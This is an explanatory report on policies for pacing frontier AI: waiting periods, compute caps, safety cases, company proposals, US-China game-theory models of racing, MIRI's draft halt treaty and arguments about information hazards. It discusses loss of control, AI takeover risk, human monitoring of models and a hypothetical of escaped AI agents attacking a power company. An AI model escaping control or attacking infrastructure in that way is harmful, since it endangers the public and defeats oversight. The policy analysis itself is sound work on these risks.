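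Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects the people assessing safety cases to give way to pressure from companies to approve them. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so assessors would rely on unprincipled judgements. The companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Regulators could also favour one company over another without anyone being able to prove it.

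He thinks even perfect assessors would not be enough if they only blocked dangerous uses of models, and he compares this plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only at the edge. Thieves could steal a company's algorithms and build the dangerous model themselves. Companies might also avoid releasing models, or testing how well the models can hack, in case the results counted against them.

### A waiting period

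A waiting period before a company can use a new model to help improve later ones requires much less judgement about safety. Auditors need to know when training ended and have records of what the company's staff and AI agents have done with the model since.

Lifland and his colleagues expect Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days to gain only two to five months, depending on the milestone, and would prefer a longer one. *How to pace the US frontier* suggested nine months, and Westover suggests six as a stopgap.

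The rule delays research more when the danger it addresses is greater. If a new model makes research only 1.1 times as fast, waiting 90 days to use it sets research back by about eight days. If the model makes research three times as fast, the same wait sets it back by 60 days. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will amount to much can therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow research very little. The public would also get access to new models before the company could use them in its own capability research, whereas now the company uses them first.

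The rule needs a clear definition of a new model. Amodei would apply it to models with "significantly greater capabilities", which leaves the same loophole for small updates as Anthropic's own 14-day wait. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that it would be hard to say when training ends. If every update restarts the waiting period, engineers can't fix a fault in the model they use for research without waiting again. If updates don't restart it, a company can finish a weak model, wait out the period and then make the model stronger. The rule must also apply to rivals, who could otherwise buy access to the new model on its first day and use it in their own research.

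Any exception for safety work creates another gap in the rule. The group would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

### A research compute cap

Capability research needs computing power for training, for experiments and for running the AI agents that do some of the work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies measure how much computing power they use for this research, publish the amount and then reduce it. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the user, the type of chip, the hours and, depending on the job, the model and data involved. Staff and AI classifiers would label each job by whether it could make AI more capable. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and publish the totals, and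 an independent auditor would check them.

In the proposal's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capability research and 19 per cent for serving customers. A cap on capability research would force it to move much of that 64 per cent to customers, safeguards and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive progress by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up a more lasting arrangement.

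A simplified calculation shows how a one-year delay might arise. Cutting the share from 64 per cent to 15 leaves research with less than a quarter of the computing power. If the speed of research varies with the square root of computing power, research runs about half as fast, and a year's progress takes about two years. If it varies with the fourth root, a year's progress takes about 17 months. The estimate depends on how much research slows when researchers have fewer chips but just as many ideas.

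A cap set as a percentage also loosens as companies grow. If a company doubles its total computing power every year, 15 per cent of the new total will exceed its original research budget after just over two years. Westover's stopgap avoids this by fixing the limit at zero or at 10 per cent of end-of-2026 spending.

Casper (2025) warns that limits on computing power are practical only with clear accounting standards, because it is often unclear what to count. A company could hide chips or misreport how it uses them. It could also pay another firm to generate training data, or learn from its customers' conversations with a model, so that computing counted as serving customers helps train the next model. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid frontier companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data.

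The group would require companies to publish their safety research, to discourage them from disguising capability research as safety work. In one version, at least 70 per cent of a company's computing power would serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent would go to safety research, with the code and results made public apart from approved exceptions. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would be funding research that its competitors could also use. But it might also keep its best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would start with a safety share of about 5 per cent and raise it only if the arrangement worked.

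### Which rule should come first?

In August the AI Futures Project's best guess at the ideal system was a limit on assessed risk, which can allow fast progress while models are safe and slow it when they become dangerous. A fixed compute cap delays progress mostly early on, when models are weaker and less able to help with safety research. But the group thought a limit on assessed risk would take more preparation than simpler rules. By the end of November, Lifland and Westover were arguing that governments should not start with safety cases. A cap treats every company alike, and auditors can enforce it without first deciding how dangerous a model is. A company that slows down now also gives its rivals more reason to trust it than one that promises to stop later.

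Amodei would rather use capability thresholds than cap computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he doesn't suggest any values. A company could still advance quickly if its safeguards kept up. But the agency would have to recognise adequate safeguards, which Westover says nobody can do.

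The Institute for Progress's if-then plan borrows from both. It would redirect people and computing power only after automated research crosses a threshold of severe risk. The institute hopes that people who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on thresholds, since those who expect slow progress expect companies never to reach them. It concedes that if progress is exponential, officials may have little time to respond after a threshold is crossed.

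Leicht would use all three kinds of rule in sequence. That seems most sensible if the danger is close, because a temporary cap or waiting period could begin while assessors learn to judge safety cases. If dangerous automation is many years away, the institute's approach wastes less. Leicht fears that politicians who have prepared neither approach will respond to a crisis by shutting down one or two laboratories or banning new models outright.

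### What the company leaders propose

Amodei set out three steps in September 2026. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators. Second, democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together. Third, the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a passage in which Amodei says the second step could slow American companies only as far as their lead over China allowed. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

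On 30 November Amodei proposed an American law for frontier companies, with five principles. Diario TI gives these details:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
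3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, under a system similar to bank supervision.
4. A waiting period limits recursive self-improvement, with an exception for safety work.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds that companies may pass only with matching safety improvements.

He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law. Zvi supports both conditions but doubts that the first two principles would have much force, because a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, and kept another as its own policy.

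Other critics want a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar answered Amodei by promoting a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to outlaw superintelligence permanently. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

Hours after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improve, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what models do. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports Altman's argument that systems "vastly beyond our understanding" might also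 be beyond human control. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that he and Brockman want common standards so that careful developers don't lose out to careless ones.

One proposal is to measure progress partly by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If the model gives the words that actually come next probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/n). A model that gives each correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had floated the idea on 22 November, admitted that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.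 OpenAI also calculates the figures on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them.

The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would enforce it and what would happen to a company that ignored it. It also gives governments no particular role, so it would rely on the kind of agreement among rivals that antitrust law makes risky. And a limit wouldn't slow companies down until they reached it.

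### The White House Accord and the power to compel

The US government has already obtained a joint promise from the industry. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company could adopt all three measures and still train models as fast as before.

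It is less clear whether the government could order the companies to slow down. The AI Futures Project believes it could do so almost immediately. A reader who commented on its August post disagreed, because no existing statute mentions limits on training or on computing power for research. The president might try to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but the Supreme Court has ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs, and it might be as wary of another novel use. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct scarce resources towards national defence, but the reader doubted that courts would let officials use it to make data centres produce less. He expected a new law and the rules under it to take four to six years.

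That estimate may be too pessimistic. Congress has passed emergency laws within weeks, as it did after the September 2001 attacks, and agencies can skip the usual public consultation if they have good cause. The government also has export controls, which it used in 2026 to make Anthropic suspend two models. Because those controls govern the transfer of technology to foreigners, including foreign staff in American laboratories, they are much better suited to restricting releases than to limiting research by American employees.

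Another reader raised a weakness in the auditing that all three rules depend on. Outside evaluators now work inside AI companies by invitation, and a company could withdraw the invitation if their findings might delay its training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to enter banks. Amodei's third principle would give AI evaluators a similar right, but Congress would have to make it law first.

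## Could the United States and China agree to slow or stop?

Amodei's first reason for rejecting a halt is that an American law would not stop developers in China. In a passage of his November essay quoted by WPXI, he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and adds that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". President Trump's administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump similarly told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins".

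This is a strong argument against a long halt by America alone, and even people who want a worldwide halt accept it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if America paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The argument is much weaker against a joint halt, because calling that infeasible is a prediction about what Beijing would accept, and neither government appears to have proposed a slowdown to the other.

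Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would have the United States pause first and negotiate during the pause. This would buy time and show China that the United States takes the danger seriously enough to give something up. If the talks failed, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. If they began with a six-month lead and the talks failed after two months, they would have about four months of it left to use for caution later. The plan's weakness is that China would know roughly when the lead ran out and could keep talking until then. It would have less reason to stall if its leaders feared the technology too.

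### When each side prefers to race

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how much countries must fear a catastrophe before they would choose to pause. In the model, two countries each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause for safety. A country that races is more likely to finish first, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which would be a catastrophe for both countries. A country that pauses and still wins does so safely.

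Four quantities determine what each country should do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one country is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, if the loser does just as well as the winner, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, *C*, is a multiple of the value of winning safely.
- The uncertainty, σ, is how far luck, rather than capability, decides who wins.

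If the countries both race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A country that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If the two are equally capable and σ = 0.1, the racing country's odds rise from even to about 4.5 to 1, which is an 82 per cent chance of winning.

The tables below apply these formulas to two equal countries in a winner-takes-all race. A safe win scores 100 points and a safe defeat scores 0. In the first table, a loss of control takes 50 points from each country.

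| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America pauses** | America 50, China 50 | America 12, China 63 |
| **America races** | America 63, China 12 | America 35, China 35 |

Racing is America's best choice whatever China does. America scores 63 by racing and 50 by pausing if China pauses, and 35 by racing and 12 by pausing if China races. Racing is also China's best choice, so both race and score 35, though each would score 50 if both paused. Axios sees the same prisoner's dilemma among the companies.

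In the second table, losing control costs each country 450 points.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America pauses** | America 50, China 50 | America −37, China 14 |
| **America races** | America 14, China −37 | America −25, China −25 |

If China pauses, America now does better to pause too, because racing would cut its score from 50 to 14. If China races, America should still race. A joint pause and a joint race are both stable, since neither country gains by changing course alone. This is the stag hunt that Carlsmith describes.

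The situation changes from one to the other when *C* is about 1.6. Against a pausing rival, racing raises a country's chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and creates a 12.3 per cent chance of catastrophe, and 19.5 divided by 12.3 is 1.6. A country should pause even against a racing rival only if *C* is above about 8.9, because pausing then lowers its chance of a safe win by 24 points and, with the rival still racing, lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than three.

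| Two equal countries | A joint pause is stable if *C* is above | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

More uncertainty makes restraint easier because speed then gives less of an advantage. A smaller prize for winning also helps, and negotiators could reduce it. If each country promised to share the benefits of safe superintelligence, and the other believed it, the loser would have less to fear and both thresholds would fall.

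A wider American lead makes it safer for America to pause but gives China more reason to refuse. Suppose America would win 90 per cent of the time if both countries made the same choice. America should then pause whatever China does once *C* is above about 1. But China should join the pause only if *C* is above about 3.7, because racing against a pausing America would raise its chance of winning from 10 per cent to 33. For values in between, America pauses and China races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

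### Do governments fear it enough?

If losing control means human extinction, it seems easily more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But the result depends on leaders believing the risk is about 15 per cent, a figure the researchers chose after looking at surveys of AI experts. Suppose a government thinks the risk is 1 per cent and that racing would still give it an 82 per cent chance of beating a pausing rival. A joint pause is then stable only if losing control is at least about 38 times as bad as winning is good. Trump called the technology "almost completely good" in November, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so he probably believes the first table describes his situation.

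Roussel and colleagues think governments are growing more afraid of AI. They cite the open letters of 2023, polls in which most Americans said AI was a risk to humanity, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries, including China, signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Most of this is evidence about experts and the Western public, and none of it shows how Chinese leaders rate the danger. Trump also revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

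The paper has not been through peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. The paper lists many simplifications. The countries choose once, although in reality each could watch the other and change course. It includes only two countries, each acts as one person, and both see the same cost. Neither country has the middle option of continuing with more care, and the race ends when somebody builds the first superintelligence.

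For anyone who wants a long halt, a more important assumption is that a pause removes all risk of losing control, and that one of the two countries then gets a safe superintelligence. If superintelligence might still be unsafe after years of waiting, pausing is worth less than the tables suggest. The model also does not include inspections. In the second table, a country that pauses while its rival secretly races scores −37, the worst result there, so each country would want to check on the other before relying on a deal.

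### A draft agreement to halt

The most complete plan for such checks comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who published the full text of an example treaty in November 2025. America and China would lead a coalition, sit on its executive council and add other members over time. Members would stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and keep using the models they already had.

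The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP), that go into a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

These limits are strict enough to stop anyone from training another model the size of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The team chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and it considers setting them too high far worse than setting them too low.

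To enforce the limits, the coalition would find the world's AI chips and gather them in monitored sites. Nobody could keep computing power equal to more than 16 H100s anywhere else. The H100 is an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the forbidden level. They would reach the level that requires approval in only a week, so inspectors couldn't catch every breach of the lower limit by looking for large clusters.

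Finding the chips would require supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, power-use data, whistleblowers, spies and inspections at short notice. The team rejects voluntary registration because each power would assume the other was hiding some chips. Factories would report new chips as they made them. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access to the monitored sites, to tell whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. America and China could each do their own checking, so neither would have to trust an international agency.

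Devices built into the chips might later replace some of the inspectors. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) list several in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, including a cap on the number of operations a chip will perform and licences that a chip needs to keep working. They concede that many of the hardware devices aren't ready for use. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely on inspectors visiting data centres, and both governments would worry about what else the inspectors might see.

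### Limits on research

The most controversial part of the draft is a ban on research that would make general AI models more capable or undermine the inspections. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. Better algorithms cut the training computation needed for a given result to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a laboratory could achieve with 10²² FLOP what takes 10²⁴ today, without needing anyone's approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own.

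A research ban is harder to verify than a limit on chips, because people can develop ideas without a data centre. The team argues that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview them, protect those who report violations and rely on ordinary intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of secret research. Work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars could continue.

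These checks might expose a large secret programme, but a dozen researchers who keep quiet would be much harder to find, and a secret project would need fewer people as AI models take over more of the research. The team foresaw a related difficulty and wrote that a halt must come before AI can do much of the work of AI development, because otherwise governments will have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. That point is much closer now than when the draft appeared. If Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, an inspector who confirms that a data centre is running only old models hasn't ruled out forbidden research there.

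### Countries that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues guess that if only America and China halted, another country would catch up in a couple of years. Members of their proposed agreement would therefore deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside it, and would offer countries that joined both security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go on to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work by other means. The draft compares this to past interventions against nuclear programmes. The threat might work against a small country, but against a nuclear power it could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to help prevent. If America or China walked out, the other would have few good options.

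A country that left the agreement could also start a large training run quickly, because the draft preserves the chips needed for one so that people can keep using current AI. The team considered scrapping the chips and the factories that make them, which might force a defector to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but kept them as a political compromise.

The team says that the treaty would give up America's technological lead, that inspections could expose secrets, and that the treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. But the team thinks unrestrained development would concentrate power much more than the treaty would. It also admits that no government is ready to sign and suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

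*AI 2040* sets out a plan to slow AI development rather than halt it. People would lose fewer of AI's benefits, so a government that doubts the case for a long halt might still accept a slowdown. But violations are harder to spot when some large training runs are legal, and both countries would move closer to dangerous systems while inspectors looked for violations.

### How could an agreement end?

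Negotiators also need to settle how the limits would loosen. A state that hopes for large benefits from AI has less reason to sign if the limits never loosen, but the agreement achieves little if they loosen too easily. In a July workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looks for an answer in earlier arms-control and environmental treaties. None of these treaties defines success and ends when the parties achieve it. Most set a fixed term or let a member leave.

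Both methods have gone badly at times. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships that countries had yet to build, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and the limits lapsed two years later. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause that allowed withdrawal after "extraordinary events". North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and other members still dispute whether it had the right to.

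Finke considers several tests for when to loosen a limit on training compute. The parties could wait for a period without serious AI incidents, but somebody who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. They could leave the decision to a council of experts, though governments may be unwilling to give it that much power. They could wait until the world had set up one joint AI project, but then any country essential to the project could block the end of the agreement by staying out. Evidence of progress in safety research would be the most accurate test, but nobody can yet specify how much progress is enough.

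He therefore recommends putting the limits in place first and working out the test later:

1. The agreement runs for five years.
2. During that time the parties set up a new organisation, which proposes conditions for raising the limit. The conditions must deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society.
3. If the parties can't agree on the conditions after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.
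4. A country may leave because of extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice.

Finke bases the notice period on how long it takes to build a data centre. He imagines a country outside the agreement getting enough chips for a frontier training run and starting to build one. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

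This plan avoids the permanent halt that Barnett fears, and raising the limit in steps would reduce the jump at the end. But an extension needs agreement, so a country that wants the limits to end can reject every proposed condition and wait for them to expire. Companies that expected this would spend the fifth year preparing to race. Finke's example also limits only computing power. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a training run at the same limit after five years would be equivalent to one using 243 times as much computing power at the start, so the agreement would be much less restrictive even before anyone voted to loosen it.

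### What the two governments have done

China's first public response to the pacing proposals was hostile. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the essay. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes an expert who called Amodei's rhetoric about China "hostile" and "groundless". These criticisms were mostly about the attempt to hold China back, so they are little help in judging whether Beijing would accept limits that applied equally to both countries.

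Within two weeks the governments were discussing AI anyway. On 24 September the Chinese commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange is due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

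It is unclear whether that exchange took place as announced. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create the alert channel, so the channel apparently didn't exist yet. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Neither government seems to have published an account of a separate session of the dialogue.

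An incident channel could help in an emergency, though it wouldn't slow either country's research. If escaped American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing would need to learn quickly that Washington hadn't ordered the attack. Shared testing methods might help with a later slowdown, since two governments that measure danger differently would struggle to agree on a threshold.

The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting concerns the military use of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Bessent also said it had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That may be why the leaders could agree,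 since neither country has to train its models more slowly to keep the promise.

The leaders sounded further apart on wider rules. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi called for the two countries to work on AI safety together and keep the technology under human control. Xi did not commit China to anything specific. Trump was more flexible afterwards. Frudd reports that he spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted moderate safety regulations, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition would probably rule out a halt to frontier training, but it might allow a short waiting period that applied in both countries.

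Meanwhile, the United States is trying to widen its lead. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Amodei supports three bills that would restrict exports further, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Chip controls could help enforce an agreement against countries outside it, but they also give China reason to suspect that pacing is a way to keep it behind. An American offer would be more credible if it included something China wants, such as more chips on the condition that it keeps them at inspected sites.

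Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Any proposal to slow AI would compete with tariffs, farm exports and chip controls for their attention.

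## What are the arguments for keeping quiet?

Public warnings may persuade governments to restrict AI, but they may also persuade them to race to build it. Some of the people who fear AI most have therefore argued for saying less about it.

The following arguments are meant to show that silence makes people safer. Companies also have other motives for secrecy, such as protecting their profits or avoiding a public backlash, but those motives are not evidence that silence is safer.

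### Warnings can advertise the prize

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, studies the harm that true information can do when it spreads. Three of the types he defines bear on AI:

- A data hazard comes from details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A capable team can work out the details, and may need only a demonstration that the thing is possible.
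- An attention hazard comes from drawing notice to a powerful possibility, even if anyone could already have read about it.

Warning about a danger can help an enemy choose among the countless ways to do harm. If a country's experts talk mostly about defending against viruses, they suggest to its enemies that viruses make better weapons than explosives or chemicals. Warnings about AGI can likewise suggest that it is worth funding. The people looking for such ideas are mostly investors, companies and governments, who need not intend any harm.

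Governments that are warned about AGI will hear that it would be both valuable and risky, and they may believe only the first part. Even if they believe both, the warning could lead them to race. Suppose a government puts the advantage of racing at 10 and the expected loss from a catastrophe at 12, so it holds back. If a warning doubles its estimate of the advantage to 20 but raises its estimate of the loss by only half, to 18, the government joins the race.

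Bostrom himself points out that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an enemy who notices may conclude that the idea is valuable. The hazard also shrinks as an idea becomes familiar. Few investors had thought about AGI in 2010, but governments now compete openly over AI and would learn little from another speech about how powerful it could become. They are less convinced that it is dangerous, so a warning can still change their minds. Attention hazards are now a better reason to keep quiet about specific possibilities that few people have considered, such as an unusual way to misuse a model, than about AI in general.

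### Did alarm help to found the AI companies?

People who worry about attention hazards often say that early warnings about AGI helped create the companies now building it. They usually cite Yudkowsky's role in DeepMind's funding.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference run by the institute that later became MIRI. *Some Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists their talks, and the title of Hassabis's includes the phrase "a new approach to AGI". According to a *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a history of DeepMind, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel, who invested in their company. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, also credits Yudkowsky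 with the introduction to Thiel and with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders.

This is good evidence that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind to find money, but weaker evidence that his warnings did. MIRI (2024) recalls that he and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI turned to the alignment problem in about 2003. Thiel may have picked up Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for AI and ignored his warnings. Another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, on LessWrong, says that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because so few others were, and that he stopped by late 2012 because the company had become too expensive and mainstream. He might therefore have backed DeepMind without hearing any warning.

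Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives money to AI safety research, also invested in DeepMind. People sometimes exaggerate his role. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, an investor who is evidently Tallinn says he did not invest in the first funding round, and that his fund joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

The evidence is stronger for OpenAI, because its founders wrote down their fears at the time. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a May email to Musk, which came out years later in their lawsuit, he said it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman, Musk and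 others announced OpenAI that December. They had other motives, including ambition, but alarm about one AGI company clearly helped to produce a second. Amodei's account of why he helped to found Anthropic suggests that alarm helped to produce a third.

An often-repeated anecdote adds little to this, and the emails and posts from 2015 are much better evidence. Farrell (2025) writes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. But Altman posted in 2023 that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the peace prize for speeding up AGI, since he had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was recalling this eight years later, and teasing a critic who thought OpenAI's work could kill everyone.

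This evidence doesn't show how much the warnings sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Neural networks were improving for ordinary scientific and commercial reasons, and the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition came from a university laboratory in Toronto that was not trying to prevent a catastrophe. The warnings probably affected who leads the AI industry more than whether the industry would exist.

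Successful products have also advertised AI, probably far more than warnings have. In an October 2022 email that Willison reproduces, Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT instead, and investors invested heavily in its rivals. A free model might have discouraged competition more than ChatGPT did, but ChatGPT's success shows why demonstrating AI can be more hazardous than warning about it.

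### Knowing a rival's position

Secrecy might also slow a race that has already begun. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how much care competing teams will take. Each team has a fixed skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

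A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone's skill is public, the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, and the leader's safety level is *s*. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ ÷ *e*. If the leader were more careful than that, the second team would do better by overtaking, so the leader sets its safety at Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

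With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.3. Winning would be worth nearly 0.3 to the second team, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it let the leader win. When the leader chooses 0.4, the second team gets 0.2 either way, so it has no reason to cut safety further. If the enmity fell to 0.2, the leader could be completely safe with the same lead.

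Armstrong and his colleagues compare this with two other cases, one where each team knows only its own skill and one where no team knows even that. The table applies their formulas to a race between two teams. Each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, so a higher μ means skill matters more and cutting corners helps less.

| Enmity | μ | Disaster if nobody knows any team's skill | Disaster if each team knows only its own | Disaster if all skills are public |
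|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

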